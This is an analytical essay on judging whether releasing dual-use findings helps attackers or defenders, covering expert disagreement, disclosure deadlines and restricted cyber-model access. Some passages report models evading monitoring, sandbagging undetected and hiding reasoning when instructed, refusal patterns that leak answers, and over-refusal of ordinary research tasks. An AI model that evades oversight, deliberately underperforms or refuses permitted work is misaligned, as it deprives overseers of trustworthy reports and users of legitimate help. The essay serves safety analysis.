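There seems to be no published study in which several experts or AI models judged whether releasing the same item would help attackers or defenders more. The closest evidence is about the size of the risk, which is a simpler question.

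*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) reports a study that recruited 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students in 2021. The participants assessed up to four real projects from iGEM, a competition in which student teams engineer organisms. They answered questions adapted from US government guidance, rated the overall risk of misuse from 1 to 5, and considered eight safeguards, from extra training to stopping the project.

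For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two randomly chosen experts agreed on about 60% of the eight safeguards, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The experts' ratings varied as much as the students' did. The experts' estimates of how much current synthetic biology research could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

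The project with the lowest average risk rating was an attempt to make a fungus better at killing cockroaches, and none of the experts who assessed it wanted to stop it. iGEM, however, regards the project as a near miss and adopted new rules for such work afterward. The ratings don't show whether iGEM was too worried or the experts weren't worried enough.

The study probably overstates how much real committees disagree. Greene and colleagues chose projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous, asked reviewers to work alone, and did not let them question the project teams. Several reviewers complained that they lacked information. On the other hand, someone judging the balance has to compare the help to attackers with the help to defenders, and can misjudge either.

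People agree much more when they answer narrow technical questions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, eight people scored threats by filling in 21 fixed items, from which the researchers calculated a severity band. Two raters' answers produced the same band about 92% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, which can be high if most threats fall into one band. The raters also had to judge only how bad each threat was, not who would learn about it or how quickly anybody would respond.

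Adding more experts doesn't always help. The raters in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) scored AI systems' answers to people with mental health problems, and they agreed poorly on every factor. Their overall agreement was about 0.25 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes cases, and the disagreement was systematic because they held different views of good clinical practice. Averaging reduces random error, but averaging judgments based on incompatible principles may produce one that neither side would defend. If biosecurity specialists differ in the same way, perhaps over how much weight a remote catastrophe deserves, a larger panel will make the answer more stable but not necessarily better.

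AI models also differ in what they refuse. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, using 61 ordinary research tasks adapted from published work and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on ordinary tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous tasks. Most combinations refused the ordinary tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

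Most of these refusals came from company filters that run before the model does any reasoning and seemed to react to alarming words. When the researchers asked models to judge a task instead of performing it, some models recognized a few more hazards, but there were too few unfiltered answers to be sure. Wintermute and colleagues also stress that nobody can say how many ordinary tasks a model should refuse. They think the answer depends on human values and on who is using the system, and they see no consensus among developers about how much research value to give up for safety.

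### Can judges forecast what people will do?

To choose values for c and q, the judge has to predict what attackers will discover, how soon defenders will respond and whether the response will work.

Experts can misjudge even what models can already do. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist thought there was a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent didn't expect models to match such a team until after 2030, but when the researchers tested this, they found that models already had.

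Someone who relied on the 0.3% figure would have been using an estimate that was already out of date in at least one respect. The respondents needed a fact that nobody had yet measured, so they were not careless. Most facts about what criminals know have not been measured either.

AI models may now forecast as well as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. Good Judgment, a forecasting firm with an interest in the reputation of human forecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared improving models with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, notes that professional forecasters still lead individual AI systems on another leaderboard. It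 also cautions against relying on studies that test models on past events, because information about the outcomes can leak into the test.

Even if the institute is right, the result may have little bearing on releases. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench draws its questions from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and finance. For the market questions, it gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had beaten that price. A model that just repeated the price would therefore have looked very good. There is no market in whether criminals will discover a secret method, and opening one would reveal that the method exists.

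Knowing the subject may not help much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared specialists with superforecasters on 38 near-term questions from a 2022 tournament about long-term risks. The answers were all known by mid-2025, and the two groups were about equally accurate.

Unlike a forecaster, who learns whether a prediction was right, a judge can decide thousands of times whether an answer favors offense or defense without learning how often it got the direction wrong. If an answerer releases a finding and criminals later use it, nobody can observe whether the criminals would have found it anyway, and if the answerer withholds the finding, nobody can observe the attacks it would have prevented.

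### Release is permanent, and delay has a price

Withholding a finding is easier to reverse than publishing it, because a researcher can publish later but can't make people forget. The American biosecurity board first advised withholding details of the bird-flu papers and then advised publishing them, so the journals could still follow the new advice. If the board had first approved publication and then changed its mind, the reversal would have achieved little. The Soviet censors who cleared Ufimtsev's work couldn't recall it from the American engineers who used it.

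AI developers have used this asymmetry. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, at first sent the larger trained versions only to researchers who asked by email. Several months later the team let anyone download them, after which it could no longer limit them to those researchers.

Most releases probably won't keep favoring the same side, because conditions keep changing after the judgment. In the calculation with c = 0.5, release favors defense only if q is above 0.55. If attackers improve their methods and defenders stop 50% of attacks instead of 60%, the item starts to favor offense while it is still public. For software, the balance can shift either way, depending on how much of a program both sides have searched and how quickly people install patches.

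The range of people who can use a paper also changes over time. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that publishing a result without code or tools often prompts other people to build them, which makes the result easier to use. AI models can have a similar effect on work already in print. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with an AI model's help answered sets of biology questions about four times as accurately as beginners without it. Those tasks took place at a computer, and the earlier trial in a real laboratory found no clear benefit, so many beginners may still be unable to act on what they read. But someone who judged years ago that only specialists could follow a particular paper had no reason to expect that AI models would soon help beginners understand it.

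A judge doesn't have to foresee every change, because only the total effect over time counts. A release that helps attackers for a month and defenders for a decade may still be good. But a judge who is wrong about the later years can't withdraw the release to limit the damage.

When in doubt, waiting can make sense if the delay is likely to help settle the question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a finding has a 60% chance of preventing 10 units of harm a year for the next twenty years and a 40% chance of adding 10 units a year. Releasing it now prevents 2 units a year on average, or 40 in total. If a year of research would reveal which it does, waiting and then releasing the finding only if it is protective prevents 0.6 × 10 × 19 = 114 units on average. If the research reveals nothing, waiting loses the 2 units that immediate release would have prevented on average that year.

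Suppose attackers are already using the weakness the finding would repair, so a protective finding would prevent 200 units of harm in the first year. Releasing the finding at once then prevents 154 units on average, while waiting still prevents only 114. The case for waiting is therefore weaker during an outbreak or a wave of break-ins, even if the judge is no more certain than before.

Withholding isn't perfectly reversible either, since nobody can recover the time. Sandberg describes American secrecy orders on patents, which the government can impose if publishing an invention would harm national security. The orders seem to have kept inventions out of public view, but they also reduced later research and commercial use even after the government lifted them. Perhaps engineers had moved on to other problems, or companies had settled on other designs. A judge who withholds a finding for five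 years should expect to lose some of its benefits for longer.

### Many judges and many chances

Suppose five laboratories independently discover the same dangerous method, and all want to do the right thing. Each has a 90% chance of correctly deciding to withhold it. The chance that all five decide correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. The chance that at least one publishes rises to 65% with ten laboratories and 88% with twenty.

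This is the unilateralist's curse, which Sandberg and two coauthors described in 2016. It arises when one person acting alone can affect everybody, for example by telling a secret or releasing an organism into the wild. The people involved may share the same values, but they make different mistakes, and the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If there are five judges, each can be wrong only about 2% of the time to keep the overall risk of a mistake at 10%.

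The same arithmetic helps when an item favors defense. If each of five laboratories independently has a 10% chance of wrongly withholding a useful remedy, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. Sandberg sees this as a reason for many independent funders of protective technology, because a good project needs only one of them to recognize its value.

The rule for combining the judgments decides which kind of error accumulates. If each of the five judges has an independent 10% chance of being wrong about any item, the results are:

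| Who has to approve a release | Chance of releasing an item that favors offense | Chance of withholding an item that favors defense |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Sandberg's main remedy is for the people involved to coordinate, or at least share what they know. In the table, a majority vote cuts the risk of a bad release from 41% to under 1%, but this depends on the judges making different mistakes. Five copies of the same AI model, or five experts who share an outdated belief about what attackers can do, will often be wrong together, and then a vote is little better than one opinion.

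A small panel can also miss a serious objection by chance. In the study by Greene and colleagues, two of eight experts would have stopped a project on spreading a protective virus among crops, and one of eight would have stopped a project on making psilocybin, a psychedelic drug. If those shares are typical of experts, a random panel of five, the minimum that US policy required, would have a 24% chance of including nobody who wanted to stop the crop project, and a 51% chance for the psilocybin project. Greene and colleagues add that people who already agree tend to become more confident after discussion. But eight reviewers are a very small sample, and the dissenters may have been wrong.

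A single model can repeat the problem of the five laboratories. If its judgments vary with the wording of a question, asking it five ways is like consulting five judges, any one of whom can release the item. Wintermute and colleagues found that refusals were inconsistent between runs of the same task. A user can also turn to other companies' models. In *BioTIER*, a set of questions for testing refusals in biology, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) warn that malicious people could exploit differences between models' rules, and argue for a shared minimum standard.

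Errors accumulate over many decisions even if nobody is trying to get around the rules. If an answerer receives 10,000 questions a year that it ought to refuse and misjudges one in a thousand, it gives ten answers that it shouldn't. Several answers that each favor defense, or are harmless alone, can also combine into one that favors offense.

### Which judgments stay the same

A judgment is stable if no plausible change in the estimates would reverse it, and the threshold calculation shows when that is the case. If defenders are no better at stopping the attack after release than before, so that q is no higher than b, release can't favor defense whatever the value of c. A centrifuge blueprint is an example, because it doesn't help anyone build a better shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe give two other examples in which a defense is missing. Some viruses resist vaccination, and drones can reach large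 sites such as oil facilities by too many routes to block. Instructions for these attacks would keep favoring offense unless they also had some wide protective use or somebody invented a defense that needed them.

At the other extreme, suppose that release lets defenders stop 99% of attacks and b is still 0.1. Release then favors defense as long as attackers have more than about a 1.1% chance of getting the item anyway. A flaw in an online service may meet this condition if one company can repair it for everybody within hours. The same flaw in a neglected device doesn't, so a stable judgment has to be about the flaw in a particular setting.

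Judgments are also stable when attackers almost certainly have the item already. If c is 0.99, the threshold is 0.109, so almost any improvement in defense is enough. The same is true of knowledge that gives attackers almost nothing to use, such as how to clean the air in a school. Sandberg thinks it is fairly obvious that solar power is beneficial overall and that a new, long-lasting environmental poison is harmful. He also observes that people often disagree about whether a technology is good, but less about what would make it safer.

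The clear cases in biology seem to follow this pattern. Marshall and colleagues had 15 specialists write 542 questions and sort them into three groups: a narrow set about possible catastrophes, a set about ordinary dual-use research, and a set that models should always answer. Reviewers had to reach consensus on each question, so experts can apparently agree about many questions of each kind. But this method can't show how many questions they would have disagreed about, and Marshall and colleagues say the boundary of dangerous knowledge is "currently a gradient, not a solid line."

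The judgment reverses easily for answers such as new methods of finding weaknesses, warnings about dangers that few people have noticed, and discoveries that defenders need before they can build a remedy. Each can greatly help both offense and defense, so a modest error about who will act first is enough to reverse the judgment.

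## What an answerer could do with such a judgment

An answerer that can't tell which side a finding favors can publish it or keep quiet, but it can also leave out details, attach a remedy, wait, or answer only certain people. Each option depends on different estimates, some much easier to get right than others.

### Full answers and refusals

Giving a full answer to anyone who asks requires the most accurate judgment, because the judge has to be right about which side the item favors everywhere it spreads, for as long as it circulates. A margin for error is a sensible precaution. In the earlier threshold calculation, if defenders would stop 10% of attacks without a release and 90% after one, release favors defense when attackers have more than an 11% chance of getting the item anyway. Since the 2017 rediscovery estimates differed about threefold, a judge who might be that far off should want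 an estimate of at least 33% before answering in full.

A judgment used to refuse can be less accurate than one used to answer, because the answerer can still answer later. But if attackers already have the information, refusing keeps it only from defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. So an answerer that refuses when in doubt still needs to estimate what attackers know and how much defenders need the answer.

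### Leaving out the details

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, teaches a model to give partial answers. Yuan and colleagues trained the model to choose among three responses: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer on a restricted subject, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

Researchers first had a model answer questions with a written safety policy in front of it, and a second model filtered out unsafe answers. They then trained a new model on the remaining answers without showing it the policy, so that it learned to apply the policy from memory. Under this policy, an answer counts as more dangerous the more procedures, troubleshooting, sensitive data or ideas for wrongdoing it supplies. For example, someone who asks which methods work best for car thieves gets only a broad overview of commonly known ones.

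One test question asked for the electrical specifications for remotely igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 had answered it in full, while GPT-5 withheld the numbers but pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

Deciding which details to omit is easier than judging a whole item, because the judge mainly has to estimate how much each detail would help an attacker. Omitting details works best against people who need step-by-step instructions. It does much less against people who can work out the steps themselves, as the WHO meeting concluded about the redacted bird-flu papers. It doesn't work at all if the general idea is dangerous.

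Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A reasoning model graded whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy. The improvement they found therefore shows that the model follows the policy better, which is useful only if the policy has it leave out the right details. Later researchers have also tried to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, makes them explanatory and constructive without moving the boundary between answering and refusing.

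### Attaching the defense

An answerer can also send a fix along with the finding. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI reported 304 critical software flaws to maintainers and proposed patches for them.

Including a remedy in the answer makes the judgment depend less on what attackers know and more on what defenders do. If attackers have a 10% chance of finding the item themselves, defenders must stop more than 91% of attacks to meet the earlier threshold. A patch that blocks 95% of attacks is enough if everybody installs it. If only 80% install it and nothing else protects the rest, it stops 76% of attacks, which is too few. The judge can test the patch and check how quickly people installed earlier ones, but can't look up what attackers know.

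A model can draft a repair, but people who know the system still have to decide which problems are urgent and approve the fix. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises technology managers to set aside more staff for verifying and fixing flaws. AI developers can pay for some of this work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers, partly by patching flaws in widely used projects.

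### Waiting

Delaying an answer gives defenders a head start. To choose the delay, the judge has to estimate how long defenders need and how soon someone else will find the same answer.

Anthropic is giving software maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. For reports it sends from January 1, 2027, it will cut the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It will also wait 30 days after a patch appears before publishing the full details, instead of 45. Anthropic said the old policy assumed that people write fixes at human speed and rarely find the same bug independently, and that neither is true any more.

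The lower estimate from the 2017 studies is a 6% chance per year that somebody else finds a flaw, which is only 1.5% within 90 days. If AI tools raised the chance to 20% per month, an invented figure, it would be 49% within 90 days. Keeping a flaw secret for long would then often mean that an attacker knew about it and most users didn't.

A shorter deadline helps only if maintainers can meet it. Anthropic was holding serious reports that had passed the 90-day deadline, and it is giving those maintainers 30 more days before it publishes. If they can't fix the flaws by then, attackers will get the details while the software is still vulnerable. Anthropic will include a patch with its reports where possible and agree on longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. The limit stays at seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, because secrecy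 then mostly keeps users from learning about the danger.

### Choosing the recipients

Selective access means giving an answer, or a model that can produce such answers, only to chosen recipients. The judge then has to know who is asking, whether they will use it for defense, and whether they can keep it from attackers, but not what would happen if everybody had it.

The earlier threshold calculation can be extended to show how much this helps. As before, c is the chance that attackers get the item anyway, and b and q are the chances that defenders stop the attack without and with a release. Let ℓ be the chance that the item reaches attackers through a recipient. Attackers then have the item with probability c + (1 − c)ℓ, and selective access favors defense when

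$$\ell < \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{q-b}{1-q}$$

The table uses b = 0.1, q = 0.6, and an independent 0.1% chance that each recipient leaks the item. All these numbers are invented. Public release would favor offense in every row.

| Chance c that attackers get the item anyway | Highest acceptable chance of a leak | Most recipients the judge can allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 83% | 1,790 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 149 |
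| 0.01 | 1.3% | 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.13% | 1 |

If attackers are fairly likely to find the item anyway, a judge can share it with many defenders and tolerate quite careless vetting. If hardly anyone else could find it, even a small group is too many people to share it with. The table also assumes that the recipients can protect everybody, which is roughly true of a company that updates its own browser but much less so of a consultant who advises a few clients.

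### How Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing's launch partners, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would join. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. By the reasoning above, these are good recipients because a partner that fixes its own code also protects the people who rely on it.

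In the same announcement, Anthropic said it knew of no developer with safeguards strong and precise enough to offer these abilities to the public. Later that month, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards. It also gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes as the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas.

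Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains how the company divided access to the next version in September. Any customer could use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. If someone asked for an exploit or a simulated break-in, the system passed the request to one of Anthropic's Opus models. Most biology research requests went to Opus too. Vetted organizations could apply for Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards for their field. Passing a request to Opus is a cautious kind of partial answer, because the public can already use those models and the asker learns little that was not available before.

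Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to some US organizations. By October, Anthropic offered security professionals three tiers of access, with Mythos 5.1 among the models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). It kept the same division in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic said the safeguards were just as robust. According to unwire.hk, vetted security teams in the US public sector could use Mythos 5.2 through a government cloud service as of December 1.

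OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of the company's Daybreak program. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work and to refuse less. OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and the results depended almost entirely on who was asking. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% for Red users.

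OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced similar limits for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. At first, only a group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and Daybreak Blue users were to follow. The public version can review and patch code but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research, to selected Red customers and planned to extend it to all approved Red customers within weeks.

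### What restricting access costs

OpenAI checks identities, monitors use, limits what customers may do and requires legal attestations. Since September 1 it has also required individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys. These measures make it harder to impersonate a defender, but they can't show what a real customer will do later.

A recipient can also be both a defender and an attacker. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* relays a *Financial Times* report from June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. If the report is right, vetting did not fail, because Anthropic knew who the customer was. Whether those operations count as misuse depends on who is judging, and the agency's targets would presumably consider them misuse.

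The developers run these models on servers they or their cloud partners control, so they can cut off a customer who misbehaves, but they can't recall answers the customer has already received. Other companies can also train a model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale and can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards. It also says its techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99%.

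How much secrecy protects also depends on what other models can do. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tested. At least one other model had found each of the rest, so restricting Mythos hides those bugs only from attackers who can't use that model for the same purpose.

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. If 100,000 recipients each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the same item, as in the table, a leak would be practically certain. A judge who wants to keep an item secret will therefore usually have to leave out some of the defenders who need it.

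The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a report that some security researchers with only Blue-tier access feel at a disadvantage, because attackers can remove the safeguards from openly available models. OpenAI had said that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. It has since backed a $1 billion program to subsidize access for government agencies and providers of essential services with limited resources.

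Even approved defenders may be unable to make full use of a model. India's cybersecurity agency tested Mythos only on small datasets because it was wary of exposing sensitive government data to a model on someone else's servers.

A company that selects the recipients gains power, because it decides who can find their own weaknesses before criminals do, and it may profit from the decision. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales to cyberdefenders as a critical source of revenue and that the company declined to name the organizations testing Astra. Governments can also intervene, as when the US government ordered the suspension of all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although both Fable 5 and its successor were available to customers by September.

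Outsiders can't easily check whether the selection is working. Some participants in Anthropic's pilot reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many the participants fixed. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Discoveries nobody else could make

An answerer far more capable than any human would often be the only source of its discoveries. In those cases, it couldn't excuse a harmful answer by saying that attackers would soon have found it anyway.

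Withholding an answer would be unusually effective, since nobody else is about to publish it. But nobody else is about to discover the cure either, so people whom the answer would have saved would die because of the answerer's decision. Both conclusions hold only while no other system is as capable as the answerer. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If superintelligent systems spread that quickly, a judge would have months rather than decades to prepare a defense.

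The answerer might also be able to design the defense. For example, it could describe a vaccine without describing the more dangerous future virus it is meant to protect against, or help rewrite old programs in languages that prevent certain kinds of flaw without listing the flaws. This could work much better than the options open to the committees that debated bird flu, which had to decide what to do with papers that already existed.

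Testing a vaccine, manufacturing it and persuading people to take it would still take time. A defense can also reveal the attack, since a capable reader can work out an attack from, for example, a software patch. And if the answerer leaves out the explanation, people have to adopt a remedy without fully knowing what it is for.

### Refusals that give the answer away

Suppose somebody asks whether there is a cheap way to disable a certain type of power station, and thinks the chance is 1%. If the answerer says no when there isn't one and refuses only when there is, the asker learns from a refusal that the method exists. The asker can then ask narrower questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility among about a million, even if the answerer never describes the method.

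The answerer could make its refusals reveal less by also refusing 5% of the questions with harmless answers. A refusal would then raise the asker's estimate that the answer is harmful from 1% to only about 17%. The answerer would have to refuse the same question every time, however people phrased it, or they could ask again. If it refused all questions about attacks on power stations, a refusal would reveal nothing, but engineers would get no help in protecting the stations.

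If an answerer refuses because of what it found, the refusal always reveals something about the finding. Rules that depend only on the question avoid this problem because the answerer can apply them before it works out the answer.

### Letting the answerer judge

The argument for letting a superintelligent answerer judge each answer is that a harmless-looking question can have a dangerous answer. Somebody might ask about an obscure property of a material, and the correct answer might include an easy route to a weapon. Only a judge that knows the answer can see the problem. Nobody could have written a rule for this in advance, and a rule broad enough to catch it by accident would also block most chemistry questions.

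The answerer could also remember every conversation, and so might recognize the pieces of a plan that an attacker had split among several accounts. It could change its decisions as defenders install patches or vaccines, whereas a written rule would change only after people revised it.

Its estimates might also be much better than ours, but current models give mixed evidence. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, says that the model overestimates how new its minor variations are and misjudges which technical details matter. Anyone estimating whether attackers would find something by themselves needs to judge both of these things. A far more capable system might not make such mistakes, but it would be hard to know.

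### Rules set by people

The main argument for fixed rules is that people can check whether an answerer follows them. If it refuses a question because "releasing this would favor offense," nobody less capable than the answerer can tell whether it is right, and later events are unlikely to settle the matter. People could test its judgment on old cases with known outcomes, but it might recognize the cases. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

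Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes could, and it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. Although these results come mostly from tests with such instructions, they suggest that a system with a reason to hide its motives might succeed.

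A system with flawed goals could do a lot of harm by choosing which answers to give. It could help one country protect itself and withhold the same remedy from another, and give a plausible security reason each time. Even with good goals, it would have to settle questions that have no technical answer, such as how much weight to give an unlikely catastrophe, or whether a spy agency's break-ins count as misuse. Many people would object to a machine, or the company that runs it, deciding these questions for everyone. People would still disagree about rules, but they could debate them openly and change them.

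Rules still depend on the judgment of the people who apply them. thezvi says that Anthropic's decisions about whether a new model has crossed a risk threshold come down to "vibes," though he thinks most of them turn out well. He wanted to know what result would have triggered the next biological threshold. If nobody specifies that in advance, a written threshold does little to constrain the judgment it was supposed to replace. OpenAI's policy against answers that materially lower the barrier to harm also requires someone to decide what counts as material.

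The two approaches can be combined. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already blocks prohibited uses for everyone, even vetted users. People could similarly list what a superintelligent answerer must never release, and let it use its own judgment only to withhold more. An error of judgment could then deprive people of a useful answer but couldn't release anything on the list. The answerer's extra refusals would still reveal something, and it could still withhold useful answers for bad reasons.

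A human board could review those refusals, but its members would have to see the findings to do so properly. In the table above, a finding that attackers have a one in a thousand chance of making on their own is safe to share with at most one recipient, so a board of five would be too large. The answerer could give the board a summary without the dangerous part, but the members would have to trust that it was accurate.
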